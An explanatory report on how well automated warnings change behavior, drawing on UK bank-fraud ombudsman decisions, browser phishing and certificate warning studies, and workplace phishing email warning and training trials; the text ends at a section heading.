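# Do automated warnings change behavior? Evidence from phishing, fraud, misinformation labels and AI persuasion

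## What a warning has to do before it changes behavior

Automated warnings are messages that software displays when it detects or suspects that someone is trying to deceive the user. Web browsers display them before opening dangerous sites, email systems attach them to suspicious messages, and banks show them before customers complete payments. Social media platforms place them on posts that fact-checkers have rated false, and researchers have begun to test similar notices on chatbots that try to persuade their users. The practical question is whether these warnings change what people do, and if so, by how much and for how long.

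In 2024, Starling, a British bank, showed scam warnings to a customer, Mr D, who was paying for family flights offered by someone claiming to work for a travel agency. Starling said its app displayed the question "Could this be part of a scam?" when he added the new payee, with advice to verify the recipient and a number to call. It also said the app took him through several questions about the payment and then displayed a second, more targeted warning. Mr D sent £1,000 in April and another £1,000 in June, and the tickets never came. This is authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms in the UK, upheld his claim for a refund (*DRN-5724074*). The second warning described a "safe account" scam, in which a caller frightens people into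 moving their money to protect it, but Mr D was under no such pressure. Neither warning explained how to check that a travel agent is real.

### From detection to action

Warning research developed largely around product labels, signs and workplace hazards. Researchers in the field use the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010) describe in *Preface to the Special Issue*, to explain how a warning leads to behavior. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the warning and pay attention long enough to take in the content. Comprehension and memory come next, then beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and finally behavior. Bad lighting, other text on the label, other people nearby and other features of the surroundings can affect the process throughout. Processing can stop at any of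 the receiver's stages, according to Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*.

An automated warning needs an extra first stage, which is detecting the risk. The maker of a drain cleaner knows that the product burns skin, but a bank has to work out which payments are scams. Monzo's *Warnings when making a payment* describes how this usually works. The bank uses the details a customer enters to judge whether a payment is risky, then warns the customer or, in some cases, prevents the payment. If detection fails, the customer sees no warning. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6190711*, an investigator found that Santander should have stepped in when a customer, Mr B, made a fifth payment to a fake employer. No scammer had coached Mr B, and he had taken a later warning seriously, so the investigator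 concluded that an earlier one would have exposed the fraud. Santander disagreed. The investigator's conclusion is a reasonable guess about what one man would have done.

Whether people notice a warning depends heavily on its placement. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were working with. They also report that people notice warnings less on familiar products, and less with each repetition, an effect called habituation. People can also see a warning and remember none of it. Mr C, a company director, sent £23,500 to a scammer in November 2024 after passing four warnings and checks from his bank, Zempler. He later remembered none of the specifics, and Zempler could not prove that the first two had appeared on his screen,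 according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937*.

To understand a warning, the reader needs to learn what the hazard is, what it will do and how to avoid it. Wogalter and colleagues include all three in a good warning, along with a signal word such as DANGER to attract attention. Mr D's warnings failed here because, even after reading them in full, he could only tell a fake travel agent from a real one by stopping the payment and ringing the bank.

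In the hardest fraud cases, warnings fail because the customer doesn't believe them. In August 2024 a caller posing as Starling's security team persuaded Mr W, another company director, to move £18,050. Mr W took ten minutes to get through the bank's questions and warnings. On one screen he read the question "Is someone telling you how to send this payment" and a statement that, if so, he was talking to a scammer. The caller was dictating his answers, told him to ignore the warnings, and had got him to install a screen-sharing app with Starling's name in its header. In *DRN-5937965*, the Financial Ombudsman Service split the loss equally between bank and customer. It found that the warnings should have worried Mr W but did not explain caller impersonation well enough. Mr C's scammer described each Zempler screen before it appeared. When a warning appears as predicted, a customer who already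 half believes the caller probably takes it as more evidence that the caller works for the bank.

People can believe a warning completely and still lack the motivation to follow it. McKenna (1988), in *Warning compliance*, gave people a chemistry task with a written warning to put on a mask and gloves, and recorded who did so. Fewer people complied when complying was harder, and seeing what one other person did could raise or lower compliance however hard it was. In a safe account scam, the victim thinks he will lose his money if he stops, because the caller has told him it is about to disappear.

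The last stage, action, can come too late. When the callers pressed for more payments, Mr C grew suspicious and asked his wife. She recognized the scam, but the £23,500 was already gone.

The stages are better treated as a list of places where a warning can fail than as a fixed sequence, because people sometimes reach the safe outcome without going through the middle stages. In *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008), two people left a phishing site because they thought the warning meant the page was broken. A measurement at one stage is therefore weak evidence about any other.

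### Noticing, belief, intention and action

Studies of warnings measure four different outcomes, but their headlines often treat them as the same. The first is noticing, which is whether people saw the message or can recall it. The second is belief, which researchers measure by asking people to rate how accurate a post seems or how risky a website looks. The third is stated intention, which is what people say they would do. The fourth is action, which is what they actually do, such as sending a payment, typing a password or sharing a post.

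Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, found all four in the research on misinformation labels, each with a weakness. A long look at a warning may mean careful reading or confusion. Accuracy ratings don't measure behavior, and people may adjust their answers to seem respectable. Some studies measure "sharing likelihood" by asking people whether they would share a post ("Yes," "Maybe" or "No"), but their answers may not match what they do on a real platform. Counts of real shares record behavior directly, but people also share or hold back for reasons unrelated to the warning. The term "clickthrough rate" also has two meanings. In the studies that Zubairu and colleagues review, a high rate can be good because it counts people who click on the warning itself. In browser security, the rate is the proportion of warnings that people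 dismiss to continue, so a high one is bad. This report uses the second meaning from here on.

Questionnaires probably overestimate how often people comply with warnings. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, points out that real compliance usually has a drawback, such as having to walk around a lawn or use a weaker ant poison that leaves some of the ants alive. McKenna found that drawbacks lowered observed compliance, but a research subject who only says "I would comply" doesn't face them. Stated intentions may still rank two wordings correctly if the drawbacks would have reduced compliance equally for both.

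Wogalter and colleagues hold that researchers should ideally test every warning by measuring compliance in real environments. They concede that cost and risk rule this out in many situations, perhaps most, and that very few warnings in use had ever been tested. Software has since made such testing easier, because a browser or a bank can log what happens after each warning.

### Adherence rate and warning effect

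In April 2020, Facebook's head of integrity wrote that the company had displayed warnings on about 40 million posts related to COVID-19 during March, and that 95% of the time, people who saw the labels did not go on to view the content (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). Facebook later gave the UK Parliament the same percentage.

The 95% is an adherence rate, the share of warnings after which the person takes the safe option. It measures what people did, which makes it better evidence than a survey. But people scroll past most posts in a feed anyway, and the figure doesn't separate those the label stopped from those who would never have opened the post. If 90% of people would have skipped the same posts without a label, the label changed what 5 people in every 100 did. If 95% would have, it changed nothing. If only 40% would have, it changed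 what 55 in every 100 did. Rosen gives no comparison group, so the published figure is consistent with all three cases.

The warning effect is the difference in behavior between people who saw a warning and comparable people who did not. Finding a comparable group is hard. A bank cannot simply compare warned customers with unwarned ones, because its software picks out the risky payments for warnings. The warned customers would lose more money to fraud even if the warnings worked well. Comparing the months before and after the bank introduces warnings is little better, because scammers change their methods and the mix of victims shifts.

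Random assignment solves this. The software checks every payment and randomly decides whether the customer sees a warning for each one it flags, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the warning. The ethical objection is that the bank would not warn half of the people it suspects are being robbed. Companies can avoid this by testing a new warning against an old one, but such a trial measures only the difference between the two designs, not the effect of either compared with no warning. The trial also has to measure customers' final losses, because a person who heeds the warning and cancels a payment may still lose the money by paying another way. In Mr D's case, the Financial Ombudsman Service thought that his family would probably have paid into whatever account the seller named.

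A warning can protect only people whom the system flags, and among those only the ones who would have gone ahead without it. This gives a simple formula:

**share of harm prevented = detection rate × warning effect among those who would otherwise be harmed**

The share of harm prevented is the detection rate, which is the share of real threats the system flags, multiplied by the warning's effect among people who would otherwise be harmed. The second factor can be calculated from a trial. Suppose that 60% of customers about to pay a scammer stop when they see a warning, and 50% stop without one. The adherence rate is 60%, and the warning effect is 10 percentage points. If the warning leads nobody to pay who would otherwise have stopped, those 10 points come from the 50% who would have paid, so the warning stops 10/50, or 20%, of them. If the bank detects 90% of such payments, the share of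 harm prevented is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Of 1,000 scam payments that would otherwise have gone through, the software flags 900 and the warning stops 180.

A press release could truthfully report that the system catches 90% of scams and that 60% of warned customers stop, even though 82% of the losses still happen. Perfect detection would raise the share prevented only from 18% to 20%, while doubling the effect of the warning would raise it to 36%. Because the formula counts cases rather than pounds, the share of money saved will be lower still if the largest losses fall on people who are on the phone with a scammer and those people respond least.

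### What false alarms teach

Detection has a second problem because fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 warnings, 900 are right, or about 8%. The other 9,990 are false alarms, shown when there is no threat. A detector that sounds excellent still gives about eleven false alarms for each correct warning because genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1. Catching every fraud would raise the share of correct warnings only to 9%. Cutting the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

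A customer who makes 200 payments a year would see about two warnings annually, and on average a correct one every five or six years. She learns from experience that the warnings are wrong, and she is right about her own past payments. Yet a payment that triggers a warning has about a 1 in 12 chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1 in 1,000 for payments in general. On a £1,000 payment, that is an expected loss of £83, which easily justifies a five-minute phone call. On a £10 payment it is 83 pence, and most people would sensibly carry on. A sensible user would therefore check when the sum is large and otherwise rely on what she knows about the payee. But a scam victim also feels sure about the payee, because the scammer has worked to create that confidence.

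False alarms therefore link the two factors in the harm formula. A bank that flags more payments will raise its detection rate but also send more false alarms, and customers who learn to dismiss those will dismiss some true warnings too. False alarms can also lead customers to abandon genuine payments. If one in fifty customers who see a false alarm does so, about 200 genuine payments are lost, more than the 180 frauds stopped in the earlier example.

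The UK's Payment Systems Regulator includes part of this arithmetic in its guidance on refunds, which the Financial Ombudsman Service quotes in Mr C's case. A bank that wants to refuse a refund because the customer disregarded its warning must normally have told the customer how likely the payment was to be a scam, and text that accompanies most transactions of a similar type does not count. For the detector above, an accurate warning would read "about one in twelve payments like this is a scam". For a screen that every customer sees, the figure would be one in a thousand. Banks can estimate the probability more precisely by asking questions first, since the answers help distinguish a rent transfer from a payment requested by a stranger. The answers don't help if the scammer chooses them, as happened in Mr W's case.

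## Browser warnings about dangerous websites

Browsers cover a page with a full-screen warning in two situations, and the sensible response is different in each.

Browsers show phishing and malware warnings when a site's address is on a list of known bad sites. Google's Safe Browsing service compiles the most widely used list by scanning for pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords (phishing) or that infect the visitor's computer (malware). Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Opera use it, while Microsoft's Edge uses a rival service called SmartScreen. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, call the Google list's false alarm rate negligible, so ideally almost nobody would continue past one of these warnings.

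A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't verify a site's identity. An encrypted site presents a digital certificate, which the browser checks against a set of trusted authorities. The check fails if someone on the network is impersonating the site to read the traffic, as Syria's telecom ministry allegedly did to Facebook users. It also fails if the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set up the server incorrectly, and the browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a mistake. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off a false warning. Users may therefore well be right to dismiss a certificate warning, whereas dismissing a phishing warning is almost always a mistake.

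Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, give two reasons why Chrome doesn't simply block every listed site. A determined user might switch off Safe Browsing and lose its protection from then on, or might open the page in a browser that doesn't block it.

### The laboratory studies of 2006 to 2009

Early laboratory studies convinced many security researchers that people ignore browser warnings. In 2006 Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes and showed them a certificate warning during the task. Fifteen clicked through it without reading, and only one could later say what it had said. In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information online. Depending on the browser, 55% to 90% clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's site, and 60% to 100% did so on a university library's site. In the same team's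 survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue.

The 2008 study by Egelman and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, tested phishing warnings and included a group who saw none. The researchers told 60 people that the study was about online shopping and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent an email that pretended to be from the same company and threatened to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link, which led to a fake site. All but two people tried to open at least one of these sites.

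None of the 20 people who saw Firefox's warning entered their details. Of the 20 assigned to Internet Explorer's full-page warning, 45% did, and of the 10 assigned to its smaller pop-up warning, 90% did. The rate was also 90% among the 10 people who saw no warning, so the three warnings lowered it by 90, 45 and 0 percentage points, respectively. The groups were small, and the researchers sorted people by the browser they already used instead of assigning them at random. Differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer users could explain part of the gap between the two browsers, but probably not all of it.

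The pop-up failed because it could take five seconds to appear, by which time people were often typing, and their keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten missed it at least once. Internet Explorer's full-page warning looked too much like the browser's certificate warning. Half of the people in that group said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and those who ignored it made comments such as "Oh, I always ignore those". They had probably learned from false alarms about certificates to dismiss a phishing warning that was nearly always right.

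Laboratory studies also overstated how often people ignore warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 certificate study, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users clicked through the warning on their bank's site. But in an exit survey, 46% of participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of participants clicked through, but only 36% of those logging in to their own accounts did. The others were playing a role with fake passwords, so they risked nothing. Egelman and colleagues avoided that problem by using real purchases, but their phishing emails arrived minutes after an order with the company they imitated, which few real ones do.

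### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt studied what people did on their own computers rather than in a laboratory. Between late April and early July 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from browsers that sent usage statistics to Google or Mozilla.

| Warning | Firefox clickthrough rate | Chrome clickthrough rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
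| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which made up about two thirds of all the warnings in the study. (The paper's introduction says people ignored 9% to 23% of phishing and malware warnings, but its results give 7.2% for Firefox's malware warning.) The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six because it is based on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people using pre-release versions of the browser, who tend to be more technical than average.

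Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux users have some reason to worry less about malware, but the operating system doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake bank site.

These figures are the share of people who ignored the warnings, so the rest adhered to them. The study had no unwarned group, so it could not measure the warnings' effect directly. Still, the adherence rates are probably much closer to the true effect than Facebook's 95% was, because someone who sees a browser warning has already tried to open the page, and it would have loaded without the warning. Malware can infect a computer as soon as the page opens, so an adherence rate of 77% to 93% should be close to the share of dangerous visits prevented. It will be a little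 too high if some people then opened the site in another browser, which the logs would not show.

After opening a phishing page, a visitor still has to enter a password for the phisher to steal it. In Egelman and colleagues' study, all nine people in the unwarned group who opened a phishing page entered one. Many real phishing pages are less convincing than those in the study, so some of the people a warning turns away would have noticed the fake themselves.

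### Why people dismissed Chrome's certificate warning

Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did, a gap of 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations.

The number of clicks needed to dismiss a warning doesn't seem to explain why Chrome users continued more often than Firefox users. For one kind of warning, Chrome required one click and Firefox three. For phishing and malware warnings, Chrome required two and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still continued more often. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last of the three clicks went ahead with it, which suggests that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to.

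Part of the gap may arise because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warnings. In Chrome, she dismisses nine of ten warnings, a clickthrough rate of 90%. In Firefox, she sees only two warnings and dismisses one, a rate of 50%, though her behavior is the same. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people return to such sites, so they could not say how much of the gap this explains. Repeated warnings may also make users pay less attention to them.

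Chrome also blocked everyone from bypassing certificate errors on some sensitive sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, so its clickthrough rate excluded those warnings. Firefox let people decide whether to proceed in nearly all cases, and people were presumably more careful on sensitive sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference could explain at most 15 points of the 37-point gap.

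In August 2013, Google tested how much design mattered by randomly assigning Chrome users to one of seven certificate warnings and recording 130,754 responses (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). A close copy of Firefox's warning had a clickthrough rate of 56.1%, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own, so the design accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The copy left out Firefox's final confirmation box, where 15% of the people who reached it turned back. If the box had worked equally well in Chrome, it would have lowered clickthrough by another 8 points. Design therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap, and the rest came from differences in the users, the counting or something else.

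The experiment also tested several popular ideas about what makes a warning work. Some psychologists had found that people behave more responsibly near a picture of watching eyes, so the team added a drawing of a policeman to Chrome's warning. Clickthrough went from 67.9% to 68.9%. A drawing of a criminal lowered it to 66.5%, a real but tiny difference. Neither removing the human figure from the Firefox copy nor restyling it in Google's colors made a difference. In the Firefox copies, 98% of people who made the first click toward the site also made the second, so the second click stopped few of them. The remaining possible reasons for Firefox's advantage were the wording, the layout and the choice of default button.

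### The 2014 redesign

Google then designed a new certificate warning, and *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested its wording and layout separately. The old text said that the site's security certificate was not trusted and explained how certificates work. The new text was titled "Your connection is not private" and had one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. In the new layout, a bright blue button led back to safety. To continue, people had to click "Advanced" and then a plain gray link. The team randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four combinations of text and layout for a month in mid-2014.

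| Wording | Layout | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone added about 1 point, while the new layout with the gray background added another 26. The button for continuing was slightly larger with the new wording, which might have hidden some of its benefit. Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%, and was still 61% around the end of the year. Most people saw at most one of these warnings a month, so the novelty could have lasted a while, but if it had been the main cause, adherence would probably have fallen by more than a point.

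The success of the hidden link is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that an extra click deters almost nobody. The labels may explain the difference. In the Firefox copy, the first click was on "I Understand the Risks", so anyone who made it had already decided to continue. A button labeled "Advanced" doesn't indicate that it leads to the site, and some people may have concluded that they couldn't continue. Felt and colleagues worried about this. They watched Chrome's help pages and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link, but this is weak evidence, because people who don't know that a link exists are unlikely to complain about it. Chrome's 2013 malware warning also hid its link behind "Advanced", yet 23.2% of people got past it.

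### Obeying without understanding

The redesign also aimed to help people understand the warning, which the team considered more important than getting them to obey it. It failed at this. The team collected 7,537 survey responses comparing the new text with the text from four browsers. One question asked what might happen if respondents ignored the warning while checking email, and they could choose between a hacker reading the email (correct) and the computer getting malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, about the same as guessing. With Chrome's old text, only 37.7% did, so it had misled many people. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored a warning on Bank of America's site, 18% picked bank statements and 65% picked the option that included everything listed, even documents on their own computer.

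Better understanding and better behavior therefore came from different changes. The new text raised correct answers on the first question by more than 11 points but adherence by only about 1. Most of the rise in adherence came from the new layout, which added no explanation. In terms of the C-HIP model, people largely went from attention to action without the comprehension stage. This makes some sense given how fast people decide. They made their decision within about two seconds for half of the certificate warnings in Chrome.

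The content of a warning did sometimes matter. In the 2013 data, Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Chrome described the specific error in the main text. Firefox put that information in a later dialog box, and the type of error made little difference to what its users did. Some people were evidently reading at least a few words, or had learned from experience which errors were usually harmless.

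A warning that people obey without understanding is still useful to a designer who wants to prevent harm today, because it protects people who are hurried, confused or uninterested in certificates. But people who don't understand a certificate warning can't tell an attack from a badly configured server, so a layout that makes them leave more often will also make them abandon harmless sites. Felt and colleagues did not know which of their warnings reflected real attacks, so they could not tell how much of the rise from 37% to 62% came from people avoiding attacks rather than abandoning harmless sites.

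Warnings may also fail to protect users beyond the page they block. In Egelman and colleagues' study, 32% of those who heeded the warning and left the phishing site thought their orders would now be canceled. They still believed that Amazon or eBay had sent the email, so a phone call about the same order might well have deceived them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sites

People are more likely to ignore a warning about a site they have visited before. Almuhimedi and colleagues examined 3,875,758 malware warnings that Chrome displayed over four weeks in early 2014. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about sites they had not visited before. The daily rate ranged from 16% to 54% for familiar sites and from about 9% to 17% for new ones.

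The team also surveyed 1,397 people about imagined warnings on YouTube and on an unknown blog. People thought a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. It is reasonable to expect YouTube to be safe in general, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a particular warning, because attackers often infect respectable sites through an advertisement or a security hole. Safe Browsing lists those sites until they are clean again.

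Outside information can overcome users' trust in familiar sites. On February 9, 2013, an attack on an advertising network set off malware warnings on popular sites, including YouTube and ABC News. The clickthrough rate fell from 15% to 8%, even though familiarity with the sites should have raised it. Several news outlets had reported the warnings and advised people to heed them, and users were discussing them on social media. This drop covers only one day, but it fits the idea that people doubt a warning less when someone else confirms it.

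Phishing exploits this trust. A fake Amazon page has a new address, so the browser would record it as a site the person had never visited, but she thinks she is on Amazon, where she has shopped for years. Several people who ignored the warnings in Egelman and colleagues' study said they trusted the company. The browsing-history figures cover only malware, so the 13.1% rate for new sites may underestimate the rate for convincing phishing pages.

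### Phishing sites that get no warning

All the adherence rates above date from 2015 or earlier, and browser makers have had more than a decade to change their warnings since. The rates are good evidence that layout can matter a great deal, but they don't establish how many people heed browser warnings now. Recent research has looked more closely at how often warnings appear.

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) tracked Chrome's defenses for three years. Besides checking Google's list of dangerous sites, Chrome runs a machine-learning model on the user's device that scores each page for signs of phishing. If the score is high enough, Chrome displays a warning and reports the page to Google, which may add it to the list to protect other users. The researchers created their own phishing sites to measure how quickly Google listed them. In 2020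 the model on the device made little difference, and Google mostly listed sites that someone had reported. By April 2023 the list included 10% of the test sites within an hour and 51% after seven days.

Many real phishing sites are harder to detect because they use cloaking, which means showing harmless content to security scanners and the fake page to victims. Cloaked test sites mostly stayed off the list. The model on the device also consistently missed phishing pages without a login form. The first few hours matter most, because 75% of victims reach a phishing page before it is listed, according to earlier research that Pourmohamad and colleagues cite. A list that catches half of all sites within a week could therefore protect far fewer than half of the victims.

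Commercial tests of how well browsers block phishing pages give widely varying results. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), which at least three vendors supported, Chrome blocked 41% of 250 phishing pages in November 2025, Edge 65% and Firefox 74%. Chrome had blocked 70% in the first test of that year. An anonymous blog post, tech-news2025's *Microsoft Edge* (2026), reports that Chrome blocked 72% in the same laboratory's January 2026 test, Edge 70% and Firefox 75%. The post is a weak source, but it is a reason not to treat 41% as Chrome's normal rate.

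Tests also disagreed in 2022. The testing company CyberRatings reported that Chrome, Edge and Firefox each blocked about 90% of phishing sites, according to its press release, *CyberRatings.org Announces New Web Browser Test Results for 2022* (2022). The British consumer organization Which? found that Chrome on Windows blocked only 28%, while Firefox blocked 85%. Chrome and Firefox both use Google's list of dangerous sites, so the list alone can't explain the difference. Timing probably explains some of the disagreement between tests. CyberRatings found that Edge took 44 minutes on average to block a phishing address and Chrome took 2 hours and 19 minutes, so a tester who checks within minutes will get a much lower figure than one who checks the next day. The choice of sites also affects the results. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking browsers, but every test found phishing pages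 that loaded without a warning.

The false alarm rate looks better. None of the browsers in AV-Comparatives' November test blocked any of the 250 legitimate pages, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of around 1%, which would produce many false alarms across ordinary browsing.

Phishing is also only one kind of scam. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites and ran it on a live stream of web addresses from October 1 to 28, 2026. It identified 4,042 new scam sites in 17 categories, and at least 71% were missing from all four lists the team checked. Kaur and colleagues point out that automated defenses have concentrated on sites that steal login details. Sham investment platforms and fake recruiters can take a victim's money without a password. The 71% covers only sites that one system happened to find, and the lists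 may have added some of them later.

The harm formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much harm these warnings prevent. Chrome flagged an average of 56% of phishing sites in time across the four tests that AV-Comparatives ran in 2025, and 82% of people heeded the warning in 2013. If both rates still hold, and everyone who heeds the warning would otherwise have handed over their password, the warnings prevent about 46% of the harm. Getting everyone to heed them would raise that only to 56%, while perfect detection would raise it to 82%. For phishing sites, the weak point is now more likely to be detection than the warning itself, which was the weak point in the bank example.

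Dangerous sites that a browser fails to flag may do extra damage if people take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Egelman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on browser security indicators in which participants who first read a help file became less suspicious of fraudulent sites that triggered no warning.

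## Warnings and training against phishing emails at work

Employees see a phishing email before they see the page it links to, so an employer can step in earlier than a browser can. The email program can attach a warning to the suspicious message, or the employer can teach staff to recognize phishing. Training usually combines a yearly online course with "embedded training", in which the employer sends staff simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who falls for one.

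### Warnings on the email itself

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested warnings and training on the same workforce, at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who knew that their employer ran such tests but not that researchers were studying the results. Five of the emails linked to a fake website. The other three had an attachment designed to get the reader to enable macros, small programs that can install malware. The company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling the macros.

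The company randomly assigned each employee to one of three warning conditions for the whole study. One group saw no warnings. Another saw a short warning, styled like the standard ones in Outlook, that the email "looks suspicious". The last group saw a detailed version that also listed reasons, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address. Each group received about 39,300 emails, which gives these rates:

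| Warning on the email | Emails clicked | Emails leading to a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The short warning lowered the rate of dangerous actions by 5.1 percentage points, or about two thirds. Adding more detail to the warning made no statistically significant difference. Google's more informative certificate warning had also done little to increase adherence until its layout changed.

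Employees took a dangerous action on 2.5% of emails with the short warning and 7.6% of emails without a warning. Many employees probably never opened some of the emails, and the company didn't record which. Unopened emails lower the rates in all three groups by about the same proportion, so they shouldn't much affect the estimate that the short warning prevented two thirds of dangerous actions.

Warnings in everyday use would probably prevent less than that. The company put them only on its simulated phishing emails, so every warning employees saw during the trial was correct. Email services normally put warnings on messages that look suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, and some of those messages are harmless. Lain and colleagues point out that employees who had fallen for one test might have learned to associate the warnings with phishing, or even with tests.

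Email warnings also depend on detecting phishing, and employees helped by reporting suspicious messages with a button the company gave them. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Reports from the last five months would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails. About a third of all reports were wrong, but a second automated filter checked them, and IT staff had to review only one or two a day. An employer could use the earliest reports to put warnings on copies that other people haven't opened yet. By comparison, Google's list of dangerous sites included only 10% of researchers' test sites after an hour.

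### Why training seemed to backfire

In the same experiment, the company randomly chose half of the employees to receive embedded training. If someone in this half performed a dangerous action, their browser opened a page explaining that they had failed a test, what they should have noticed and how to avoid phishing in future. The page included a video and quizzes, but employees did not have to read it. The other half did not see this page.

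The employees assigned to training did worse. They clicked on 6.1% of the simulated emails, compared with 5.2% in the untrained half, and performed dangerous actions on 4.6%, compared with 3.7%. The gap appeared mainly among people who fell for more than one email. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on at least two emails, compared with 647 in the other half. This pattern would be expected if the training page caused the gap, because employees saw the page only after a first mistake.

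One plausible explanation, suggested by a questionnaire, is that some employees thought the company had blocked a real attack and so felt less need to be careful. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, and not all of those remembered the page. One employee in a later ETH Zurich study said in an interview that they had mistaken the page for a protective feature built by the IT department.

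### The UC San Diego Health trial

A larger trial at an American hospital system found no such harm, but very little benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Those in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the training groups who clicked saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, with content that was either generic or about the email that had just fooled them.

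Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, on average across the ten lures (the stories used in the emails to get people to click). The paper's introduction rounds this to "2%", which is easy to misread as a relative reduction. The relative reduction, estimated with a statistical model, was 9.5%.

The choice of lure affected the results far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. For the vacation message, the failure rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the training groups.

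Part of the reason is that few employees studied the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Embedded training also reaches only the people who fail a test, typically about 10% of employees per round. Yet 56% failed at least once over the eight months, including hundreds who fell for the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

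People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test than people who received one and didn't finish it. The experiment randomized who received a lesson but not who finished it, so the people who finished may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a static lesson showed no such advantage. But finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the static one took little more than a click at the bottom of the page, so the people who finished each kind could easily have differed in diligence.

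The yearly course did no better. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those who were overdue. Because the course was mandatory, there was no untrained group to compare them with. The comparison therefore can't rule out a small benefit that lasts for years, but it makes a strong short-term benefit unlikely.

Unlike warnings, training might help with phishing emails that the filter misses. The harm formula gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The short warning in Switzerland prevented 64% of clicks on the emails that carried it, while training in San Diego prevented about 9.5% of clicks overall. If both figures held in the same workplace, warnings would prevent more clicks than training as long as the filter flagged at least 15% of the phishing emails that reached inboxes. If false alarms halved the effect of the warnings, the filter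 would need to flag about 30%.

### A plain email works as well as a lesson

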